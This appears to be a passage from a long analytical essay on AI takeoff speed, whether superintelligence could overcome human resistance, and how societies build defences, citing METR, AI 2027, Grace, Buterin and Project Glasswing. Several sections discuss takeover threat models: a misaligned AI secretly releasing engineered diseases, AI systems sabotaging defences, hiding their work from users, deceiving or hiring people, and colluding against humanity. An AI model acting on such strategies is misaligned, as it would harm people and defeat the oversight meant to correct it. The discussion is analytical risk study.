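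Cotra's figure assumes that experiments are a bottleneck, so it can't be evidence that they are. The staff's reports are some evidence, although people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. If the reports are roughly right, most of what individual researchers gain is lost before the model is finished. Critics were therefore justified in predicting bottlenecks, but the bottlenecks haven't stopped progress from accelerating.

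The estimated doubling could be as little as 1.1 times or as much as 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check the team's reasoning.

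A pseudonymous blogger offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and software rewards the good ones.) Anthropic's models showed a similar change in late 2025, and the blogger asks whether Anthropic simply got the same benefit later. If so, its progress should continue at the new, steady rate, whereas a feedback loop should make it accelerate again. A single doubling of speed fits both explanations, but data from 2027 should help distinguish them.

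### Why a sevenfold acceleration may mean less than it seems

Before a company trains a language model to be useful, it trains the model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record on this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that progress on it is central to understanding how AI advances.

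METR's researchers fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity, a common form of loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that models gave the correct next token rose on average by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

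A sudden change of this kind can be explained without a feedback loop, though it looks like the start of one. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a commenter points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI's loss fell fast because the company was making up for the earlier lack of progress by fixing its methods, applying a backlog of human ideas and using computing power it already had. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) similarly observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, but doubts that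 it is.

Loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives their scores on a capability index as 127 and 149. Conversely, broader measures of capability haven't accelerated along with the recent fall in loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers hypothesized in early December that one reason is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, such as extended reasoning.

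Some of the earlier accelerations also depend on which measure is used. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster around when reasoning models arrived, but one of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure used unusual programming problems, with only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers had not focused their training on such conditions. The sevenfold figure is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved abruptly, but not that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

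### Whether AI can choose good experiments

If chips for experiments are the main bottleneck, it matters a great deal whether AI systems use them well. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one high-end Nvidia chip for 40 hours. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, had at least two try each problem under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

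Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). They found that this kind of efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If that pace continued for a year, efficiency would improve another sixteenfold, though the confidence interval for the trend implies a range from about fivefold to more than a hundredfold.

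The models' final scores, measured against the experts' results, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout the period and did not accelerate. Part of the difference may come from the method, since efficiency depends on how soon a model matches a given score, not on how far it gets afterwards. A model could reach the experts' best result quickly and then make little further progress. Even that would be valuable to a company short of chips, but a takeoff requires AI to keep finding improvements that people would not have found.

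Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. The model's probability that choosing experiments better would be enough for runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive, and it assumes that skill on eight problems with quick, clear feedback carries over to the work of a leading laboratory.

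AI does much worse on tasks where good answers are hard to define. METR included such tasks in its November assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI tests for METR, whose staff found none of them useful. Models also judged philosophical arguments worse than people did. But on programming and similar tasks, METR had found that the length of task a leading model could complete doubled about every four months. The main uncertainty is how much of AI research resembles programming rather than designing a good test.

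### Forecasts and changes of mind

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI makes a leading company's algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026, outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The project did not treat these dates as certain, and co-author Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028. In early 2026, the project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about two-thirds of the expected pace.

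By November the scenario no longer looked too fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, places METR's estimate for Anthropic several months ahead of it, and Cotra thinks the estimate points to an earlier date than the scenario's authors had projected. Both judgments rely on the pace having doubled at one company. If it rose only 1.4 times, METR's lower figure, the lead would shrink or disappear. So far the scenario has described AI speeding up AI research well, but its boldest predictions, that research becomes fully automatic and that superintelligence follows within months, are for 2027.

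Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind mainly because of mathematics, where AI went in about two years from struggling with school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research suits such systems even better, because an AI company will adopt a training method that works for unknown reasons, whereas mathematicians want to understand why a result is true. He adds that much progress comes from persistence and from combining known ideas. One researcher told him that someone could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years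 earlier.

Critics of his essay replied that AI research is harder to check than he supposed. One of them, Cindy Wu, argued that most of the difficulty is in defining a good measure of progress, because a system that optimises a bad measure will learn to exploit the measure's flaws. Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures exist, including pretraining loss and how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game. The cases of GPT-4o and o3 suggest that no single measure is enough, although a company can use several. His argument is strongest for improvements that researchers can test on small models, and weaker for those that appear only in training runs lasting months.

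Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that such a loop is possible. In the debate that Patel hosted in November 2026, he described it as perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He said there was too little evidence to be highly confident it would happen, and gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. His median date for the automation of all work is 2040. Kokotajlo thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and expected progress to speed up a great deal afterwards. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa had used a simple model, listed in METR's *Notes*, to estimate that 99% of AI research would be automated around 2032.

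These forecasts differ by more than a decade, mostly because the forecasters disagree about what happens after AI can do most research tasks. But institutions could act too late even if the slower forecast is right. A law proposed in December 2026 that followed the timetable of the EU's AI Act would take effect in March 2030. If Erdil is right, there is up to a one-in-five chance that an intelligence explosion would come first, and if Kokotajlo is right, the chance is better than even. Both men agreed in the debate that society needs a plan for that possibility.

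### Whether people can learn as fast as AI improves

Yudkowsky's sudden jump would leave developers nothing to learn from, so it is tempting to conclude that gradual progress makes AI manageable. But a smooth process can still outrun the people who study it. Suppose safety researchers need nine months to understand each doubling of the software, and can work on only one at a time. In the earlier example, the outcome would depend on r:

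- If r is 2, the sixth doubling is complete after 18 months, when the researchers have understood only the first.
- If r is 1, the sixth is complete after 36 months, when they have understood three.
- If r is 0.7, they have understood the third before the fourth is complete, and they never fall behind again.

In all three cases, each step is at most a doubling, but the cases differ in whether people finish learning from one system before the next arrives.

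Optimists can reply that AI would shorten the nine months too, by helping with safety research. That is plausible for work that resembles programming, such as running thousands of tests. It is less plausible for deciding what to test and whether to trust a reassuring result, the kind of judgement METR's staff found lacking. If AI speeds up building models more than understanding them, more automation will widen the gap.

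Companies could also slow AI progress to give themselves time to understand their systems. Pachocki has proposed that developers adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and promise not to cross each one until they can better understand and monitor their systems. An advantage of this proposal is that the pace would depend on what people have learned rather than on fixed dates. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the discussion on behalf of Anthropic but warns that loss has drawbacks as a limit, including that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. A company at the limit could keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning, or use the time to find better ways to train the next one.

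How much weight the optimists' historical examples deserve therefore depends on how fast AI improves. If the feedback loop is weak, or chips and human decisions hold it back for many years, governments can respond to AI much as they did to ozone depletion, by finding out what is wrong and tightening the rules as they go. If the loop is strong, they will have to rely on the agencies, legal powers and tested safety methods that already exist when it starts.

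## How far superior intelligence could overcome human resistance

A fast takeoff would leave people little time to respond, but they might still win if superior intelligence gave less of an advantage than pessimists think. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence would beat humanity as easily as chess programs beat the best players. A reviewer in Lawfare thought they had left this question open.

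### The parts of the gap

An AI system could be far ahead of people in some ways and behind them in others, so it helps to consider each possible advantage separately.

Speed and numbers are the easiest of a superior intelligence's advantages to measure. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that the *AI 2027* scenario underrates human defences. He quotes its figure of 100 million AI copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. Together they would do as much thinking as 240 billion people, about 30 times the world's population, and each would do six and a half years of thinking in a day. But speed would help much less with work that depends on the outside world. A copy that had to wait three months for the result of an experiment would wait the equivalent of 600 years.

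Quality of reasoning is harder to define. A hundred beginners playing as a team don't add up to a chess grandmaster, so adding people can't make up for every difference in ability. Bostrom treats quality as a separate form of superintelligence. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman find the idea unclear and presume that such quality would emerge from enough speed and enough processors working in parallel. They point out that once a computer passes a modest threshold, it can in principle calculate anything that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. If people have passed a similar threshold, they could in principle reach any idea, though in practice it could take them a million years.

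Copies of one system might also coordinate better than people do, because they could directly share what they learned and would have no careers to protect. To affect the physical world, they would need machines they controlled or people who would act for them. A system that could hire or deceive people would therefore need fewer robots.

AI systems might overcome human resistance through numbers alone, even if they reasoned no better than people. Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, thinks humanity would have a "civilization-level problem" if AI systems with human-like skills were about as numerous as people and sought to disempower them. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, agrees that the total amount of thinking matters, and asks how much of it would serve the systems' own aims. She thinks AI systems that were together slightly more capable than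 the mathematician John von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. If AI did as much thinking as a billion people, and 99.9% of it went into work that users had assigned, the rest would still equal the efforts of a million people, though the systems would have to keep anyone from noticing it.

### Gorillas, conquistadors and chess engines

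People dominate gorillas despite being weaker, and introductions to AI risk often infer that a more intelligent system would dominate people. Grace thinks this misidentifies the source of human power. She writes that human-level intelligence on its own yields "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an ordinary American of today. Alice could spend a whole day fetching water, while Bob can easily buy drinks made on other continents. Bob can do this because generations of people shared their discoveries, and because banks and communications let strangers cooperate.

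If humans beat gorillas by pooling knowledge, AI systems might beat humans in the same way, as Grace recognises. These systems can read much of what people have written, and her best guess is that they would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating.

The analogy is also weaker because people design AI, test it and control the resources it runs on, while gorillas had no such control over humans. Intelligence doesn't always bring dominance, either, and Grace gives the example of elephants, which do not rule gnats. But gnats have no control over their future, so their survival is little comfort to humans, who want to keep control of theirs.

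The conquest of the Americas is a closer parallel, because both sides were human and the smaller one won. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, describes how Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, two years later. Francisco Pizarro attacked the larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand men, and by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, sometimes from opponents with more cannon. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can win with a modest lead in technology and cunning, even if it is disunited and knows little about its opponents.

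In the final assault, however, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, not just 500 men. Many of the allies resented Aztec rule, and the Spanish later betrayed all of them. His reliance on allies may be the most useful part of the comparison with AI. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers. In his scenario, that group wins, and by the end the advisers have become the real rulers.

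Disease helped the Spanish too. The Macmillan textbook excerpt *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* credits smallpox as much as military resources and strategy for the fall of Tenochtitlan. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox also struck Cortés's allies, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success. Even if smallpox had removed nine-tenths of the 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors, the rest would have outnumbered the Spaniards by at least eight to one. But an epidemic also weakens a state by killing commanders and farmers, so counting the surviving warriors understates the damage.

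Kokotajlo also denies that he chose only the successes, arguing that the conquistadors had few failures. But some of their failures were severe. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent from Cuba to arrest Cortés, later marched about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived. The conquests show that a small force can sometimes overthrow a large state, but not that it usually can. The conquistadors also had their own bodies, weapons and horses, while an AI system would start on computers that belonged to its opponents.

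Chess supports a different argument, that people can expect to lose without being able to say how. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives the highest human rating ever, Magnus Carlsen's, as 2882, and puts the best programs above 3600. If D is the difference between two ratings, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Against a chess opponent rated 718 Elo points higher, Carlsen would expect to score about 1.6 points in 100 games, mostly from draws. Anyone can predict that result without predicting the moves. This is why pessimists are seldom reassured when a critic finds a flaw in a particular takeover plan. The alignment researcher Abram Demski argued in response to Buterin's essay that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any people can think of.

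But chess players start with equal forces, and neither can switch the other off. A grandmaster who began with an extra queen and had hours to think should beat any program, and humanity would begin with a much larger advantage than a queen. Skill also matters less in some games than in others, and at noughts and crosses a superintelligence could only draw against a careful child. Grace guesses that there is a lot of room for improvement above human ability, which she calls "headroom", but she thinks nobody has established how much exists in the areas that matter. The pessimists can reply that people don't know all the rules of the real world, so a stronger player might find moves that people had never considered. The Inca emperor's retinue, for example, had no experience of gunfire until Pizarro's men ambushed them.

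### Whether intelligence brings power

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they think people get this power from technology. Human brains have hardly changed since prehistory, yet modern people can alter the climate and would seem superintelligent to their distant ancestors.

This leads Narayanan and Kapoor to divide the route to disaster into two steps, in which AI systems first gain power as they become more capable and then escape control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing. Those who fear superintelligence tend to assume that power will follow, so they concentrate on giving systems the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining power. Operators can give each system only the access its task requires, and install automatic circuit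 breakers like those stock exchanges adopted after the "flash crash" of 2010.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people who use AI to keep up with AI acting alone, except in the few areas where people are too slow. Grace makes a similar point about art. An AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one using the image generators of late 2022. A reader of her essay objects that if an AI is better than a person, two AIs should be better than a person and an AI. This has apparently happened in chess. Barak and Edelman recall that teams of people and programs used to beat programs alone, but they know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would add nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore depends on most important work being unlike chess.

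"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, where chance limits everyone, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. It points out that tests of persuasion often require very little of people. In one study, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others had to give up a £20 bonus to charity.

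The cases in which chatbot users became psychotic or killed themselves suggest that conversation with an AI can contribute to severe harm. These people were a tiny fraction of all users, and some were probably already vulnerable, so the cases don't show that AI could talk a general into surrendering. But persuading a few people with access to the right machines could be enough to overcome human resistance.

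Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at much of engineering, hacking and science. They doubt that it would have a large advantage in long-term strategy, which requires predictions about many people over many years. Weather forecasting shows why long-range prediction is difficult. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's weather 1,000 times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about 1,000. Barak and Edelman expect a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers to compete well with one run entirely by AI.

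The argument that intelligence gives only limited power over others is based partly on test scores from the Swedish army. Chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, because the differences in ability between these people are far smaller than the difference between a person and a superintelligence would be, and because connections and luck also affect who gets to run a company.

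A strategist doesn't always need to see far ahead. A pilot in turbulence can't predict the next gust but can correct for it quickly. Similarly, an AI that revised its plans every minute while its opponents met once a week might do especially well when events were unpredictable. One of Barak and Edelman's readers adds that an AI needs only one strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none does.

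They also thought it would be hard to train AI to pursue distant goals. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, a system reaches the reward after 100 steps only 0.6% of the time (0.95^100), so it has few successes to learn from. When they wrote, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Companies now rely on it to train reasoning models, which can complete ever longer programming tasks. The obstacle now looks smaller, though programming tasks don't involve years of dealing with opponents.

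The need for materials and human cooperation is a more lasting limit. The Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with von Neumann's help, as Grace points out. Barak and Edelman note that a takeover might require founding companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret. AI systems also lack property, votes and a right to wages, and Grace thinks people may choose not to grant them these. Kokotajlo replies that a takeover may need no new physical technology, because better software for existing drones and missile defences, together with good propaganda, might be enough.

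Grace also thinks the usual argument proves too much, because it applies to corporations. They have abilities far beyond any individual's and aims that differ from the public's, yet people mostly keep them under control. The comparison is useful, but corporations are made up of people, who can refuse orders or talk to journalists. A company staffed by AI would lose that safeguard. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that earlier work already answers her objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. Grace considers the risk a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

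### What a famous proof can show

In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. In mathematics, at least, AI can contribute reasoning that generations of talented people had failed to produce. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to far outperform people at only a few tasks and did not name mathematics as one of them, so the proof counts somewhat against their view.

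It is harder to tell how far ahead AI is. In Grace's example, several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9, but none can solve a 10. Humanity as a whole can't solve a 10 either, so the first AI to do so outperforms all of humanity, even if it is only slightly better than the best human mathematician. A far more capable AI would also solve the problem, so the result doesn't show how large the gap is.

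Mathematics also lacks most of the obstacles that make power hard to get. A failed attempt at a proof uses some computing time and alerts no enemies. Claude needed no laboratory or factory, and it worked with a mathematician who wanted it to succeed, whereas a system seeking power would face people who wanted it to fail. The proof is therefore strong evidence about the quality of its reasoning but almost no evidence about control over people or the physical world. The OpenAI models that broke into a hardened network showed a skill more relevant to gaining power, since computers control money and machinery, but they did so in a simulation.

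The proof also gives some support to Barak and Edelman's view that checking a result is easier than finding it. Users of Lean took a day to verify a proof that mathematicians had sought for 167 years. People can benefit from reasoning they could not have produced if they can check it. But nothing like Lean exists for checking military plans or political strategies, and a minister who received one from an AI adviser would have to decide whether to trust it.

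### If the defenders have AI too

Buterin objects to the ending of *AI 2027* in which everyone dies. In that ending, an AI system called Consensus-1 has taken control of the world. In mid-2030 it secretly infects most people with engineered diseases, then sprays a chemical that makes the diseases lethal within hours. Buterin complains that only the attacker seems to have benefited from the technology, although the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

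Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of four, immediate notice of infection by three, and a simple boost to the immune system by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 15 others where nobody is immune, so these measures would bring the average below one and an outbreak would die out. An attacker could design a disease that spreads more easily, and Buterin accepts that a biological war with AI would still be extremely dangerous. But he thinks a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose.

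Buterin applies the same reasoning to persuasion. A person facing a superhuman persuader could have an AI of her own, slightly less capable but loyal to her, to point out the tricks. Giving one to everybody would take a long time, but he thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions.

He acknowledges that these defences would work only if Consensus-1 does not control everyone's police and other physical security, cannot disable their defences by hacking, and does not control information so completely that nobody wants to resist.

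Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, doubts that people would have a loyal AI. In the scenario's worse ending, nobody learns how to make AI systems loyal to anyone until it is too late, so the minister's adviser could be misaligned as well. Demski adds that having more companies might not make their AI systems more independent of each other, because the companies would all use similar training methods and data. If AI systems were also building the defences, they could do a poor job on any that stood in their way.

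Tom Davidson thought such sabotage might expose the AIs. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts to make their own list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, people would have some reason to suspect it. Kokotajlo replied that staff would struggle to agree on whether the AI was treacherous or merely had different priorities. Comparing the lists could still help staff catch a clumsy system, but it would be harder to catch one that could predict which omissions would look innocent.

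The researcher Lukas Finnveden worried that several misaligned superintelligences might cooperate against humanity and share the gains. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't do better by informing on the others, since people could offer it a reward backed by law. Finnveden thought people were unlikely to offer enough, and that once the systems passed some level of ability, people probably couldn't judge which one was telling the truth. Davidson's suggestion is therefore most promising while the gap in ability between people and AI is fairly small.

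They also disagreed about how large a lead would be decisive. Kokotajlo thought defenders probably could not overcome a six-month lead. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expected that making AI safe would set a company back by more than that. Davidson considered a six-month lead manageable, because both a takeover and the defences against it would require years of physical construction.

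Buterin explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours why the answer depends on how AI improves. If every system grows exponentially, the ratio between leader and follower stays the same. If growth itself accelerates, the leader pulls away. The feedback loop between AI and AI research makes this concrete. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, and the follower is six months behind with the same number of chips. When the leader completes that doubling, its software is twice as efficient as the follower's. What happens next depends on r, the measure of how strong the loop is:

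- If r is 2, the leader is about 11 times as efficient by the time it completes its sixth doubling.
- If r is 1, it is still twice as efficient.
- If r is 0.7, its advantage has shrunk to about 15%.

Having the second-best AI is therefore good protection only if the feedback loop is weak. Sharing ideas or stealing software would help the follower catch up, but a leader that bought or merged with its rivals could leave no follower.

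Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the scenario. He still expected humanity to lose if the first superintelligence were misaligned and had the trust of its developer and the American government. For example, France might protect its power grid from hackers but still face an army of robots built in the United States and China.

### The gap and the access that would be enough

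Yudkowsky and Soares expect human resistance to fail once AI outthinks people as thoroughly as chess programs outplay them, even if it starts without a body or machinery of its own. Karnofsky thinks human-like skills would be enough, without superior reasoning, if the population of AI systems were comparable to humanity's. Kokotajlo thinks a lead of about six months could be decisive, but the AI in his scenario also has the trust of powerful people and, through it, factories and weapons.

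Buterin thinks defence becomes unrealistic if one AI gets so far ahead that nobody else even roughly keeps up. Barak and Edelman expect people to lose only if AI systems with long-term goals far outperform people assisted by AI in several key fields. Grace's two extremes, one von Neumann and a million civilisations, are far apart, and she thinks the outcome also depends on what rights and resources people give the systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think control depends mostly on access, and they expect people to keep control of a system, however capable, as long as they limit what it can reach.

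A system that wanted to survive would need more physical access to kill everyone than to rule. Coinlive reports that Buterin's proposed test for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) is whether the AI, given robot bodies, could carry on civilisation by itself if all humans vanished. A system that fails this test still depends on people to run power stations and make chips, so it would have a strong reason to keep them alive. But it could try to rule through them, as Cortés ruled Tenochtitlan for a time through its captive emperor.

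## Whether defences can be built before dangerous capabilities spread

Well-protected computers and institutions limit what a criminal or a hostile AI system can reach. In April 2026 software companies learned that AI could find and exploit serious flaws in their products, and they had reason to expect that criminals would soon have similar tools. How the companies used the time before then is the best evidence so far on whether people can strengthen their defences fast enough to keep up with AI.

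### From a new capability to the damage it does

Bernardi and colleagues trace harm from AI through five steps. A developer creates a capability (development), more people get access to it (diffusion), someone uses it in a way that could do harm (use), a harmful event results (initial harm), and wider damage follows (impact). Restrictions on developers affect development and diffusion. Adaptation starts at use, and it can take three forms:

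- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive.
- Defence lowers the chance that the use leads to harm.
- Remedy limits the damage once the initial harm has happened.

Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages written for a particular victim. A company develops and releases a general-purpose model that writes fluent, personal emails. A criminal uses it to write to the staff of an arms manufacturer. One employee falls for a message, and the criminal gets into the manufacturer's files. He sells the secrets to a foreign government, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

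The manufacturer can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping its employees' names and contact details private, and the government can deter it with a credible threat of punishment. Training, software that flags suspicious emails and a rule requiring a colleague's approval to open the most sensitive files make the attack less likely to succeed. The manufacturer can also prepare for a successful theft by storing false documents among the real ones. Governments can discourage engineers from working for the buyer, since stolen designs are often hard to use without someone who knows how the work is done.

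The three forms of adaptation multiply together, because

expected damage = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

If criminals in a country send 10,000 such messages a year, one in 1,000 succeeds, and each success costs £100,000, the expected damage is £1 million a year. If AI lets them send ten times as many messages and makes each twice as likely to succeed, the damage rises to £20 million. But avoidance, defence and remedy don't have to work especially well to offset this. If they cut the number of messages, the success rate and the cost of each success to a third, respectively, the damage falls by a factor of 27 to about £740,000, which is less than before AI.

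About 22 attacks a year would still succeed in this example. A country can tolerate 22 frauds, but not 22 successful attacks that could each kill a million people. Remedy can do much less against dangers of that size, so avoidance and defence have to be nearly perfect.

### How long people have to prepare

The five steps don't show how much time people have to build defences. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, takes up that question in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues against trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of criminals' hands indefinitely, because although the best model costs more and more to build, matching any given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first,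 but eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

She would rather use the adaptation buffer, the time between when a dangerous capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely available. During that time, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do.

Falling costs put an upper limit on the buffer. If a capability first costs C to develop, attackers can spend A, and the cost halves every h months, they can develop it themselves after

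h × log₂(C / A)

months. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and a company's claim two years later that it could match the performance for a tenth of the price. That implies a halving about every seven months. At the same rate, attackers with $1 million could build a capability that first cost $100 million after about four years.

Attackers can use a model that someone else has paid to train. Once a company publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the buffer ends for everybody with suitable hardware. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) puts the usual gap between the best models and the best open-weight ones at about eight months. How closely open-weight models follow the best models therefore matters much more than how fast training costs fall. Theft of a leading model could end the buffer sooner.

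Defenders have to find a weakness, design a fix, test it and get people to install it before a dangerous capability spreads. Toner sees two ways to give them more time. Developers can delay wide release by some months, or researchers can forecast a capability before anyone demonstrates it, so that work on defences starts earlier. She does not promise that this will be enough, and she would be pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic upheaval and a risk of losing control of AI.

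### A head start for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them without human help. Instead of releasing it to the public, the company set up Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access so they could repair important software first. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase among the launch partners, and puts Anthropic's commitment at up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security.

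Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counts about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos. These companies employ engineers who know the code and can change it without outside approval.

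Much of the internet runs on open-source software, which anyone can use and modify for free, and volunteers maintain a lot of it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By late May it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Patching a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking and repairing them.

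By November the backlog was much larger. These are the counts in Anthropic's public records on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws that the model reported | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside experts | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Marked as disclosed | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

The security company VulnCheck called the result "a staggering failure". VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, a rate of 0.6%. That comparison is unfair because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) explains that the 37,966 findings are the model's unreviewed suggestions. Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws marked as disclosed. VulnCheck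 suspects that an error in the records inflates the disclosed total. If so, the true share is higher.

The count of fixes is also too low. VulnCheck found 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), from the end of November, gives 629 confirmed patches, or about 12% of the 5,087 flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that none of these figures include flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repaired in their own products. Even so, maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws reported to them by May, and six months later the share for flaws of all kinds was no higher.

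The disclosed flaws were spread over 680 projects, an average of between seven and eight each. A maintainer who needed two weeks per flaw and dealt with them one at a time would take about 15 weeks.

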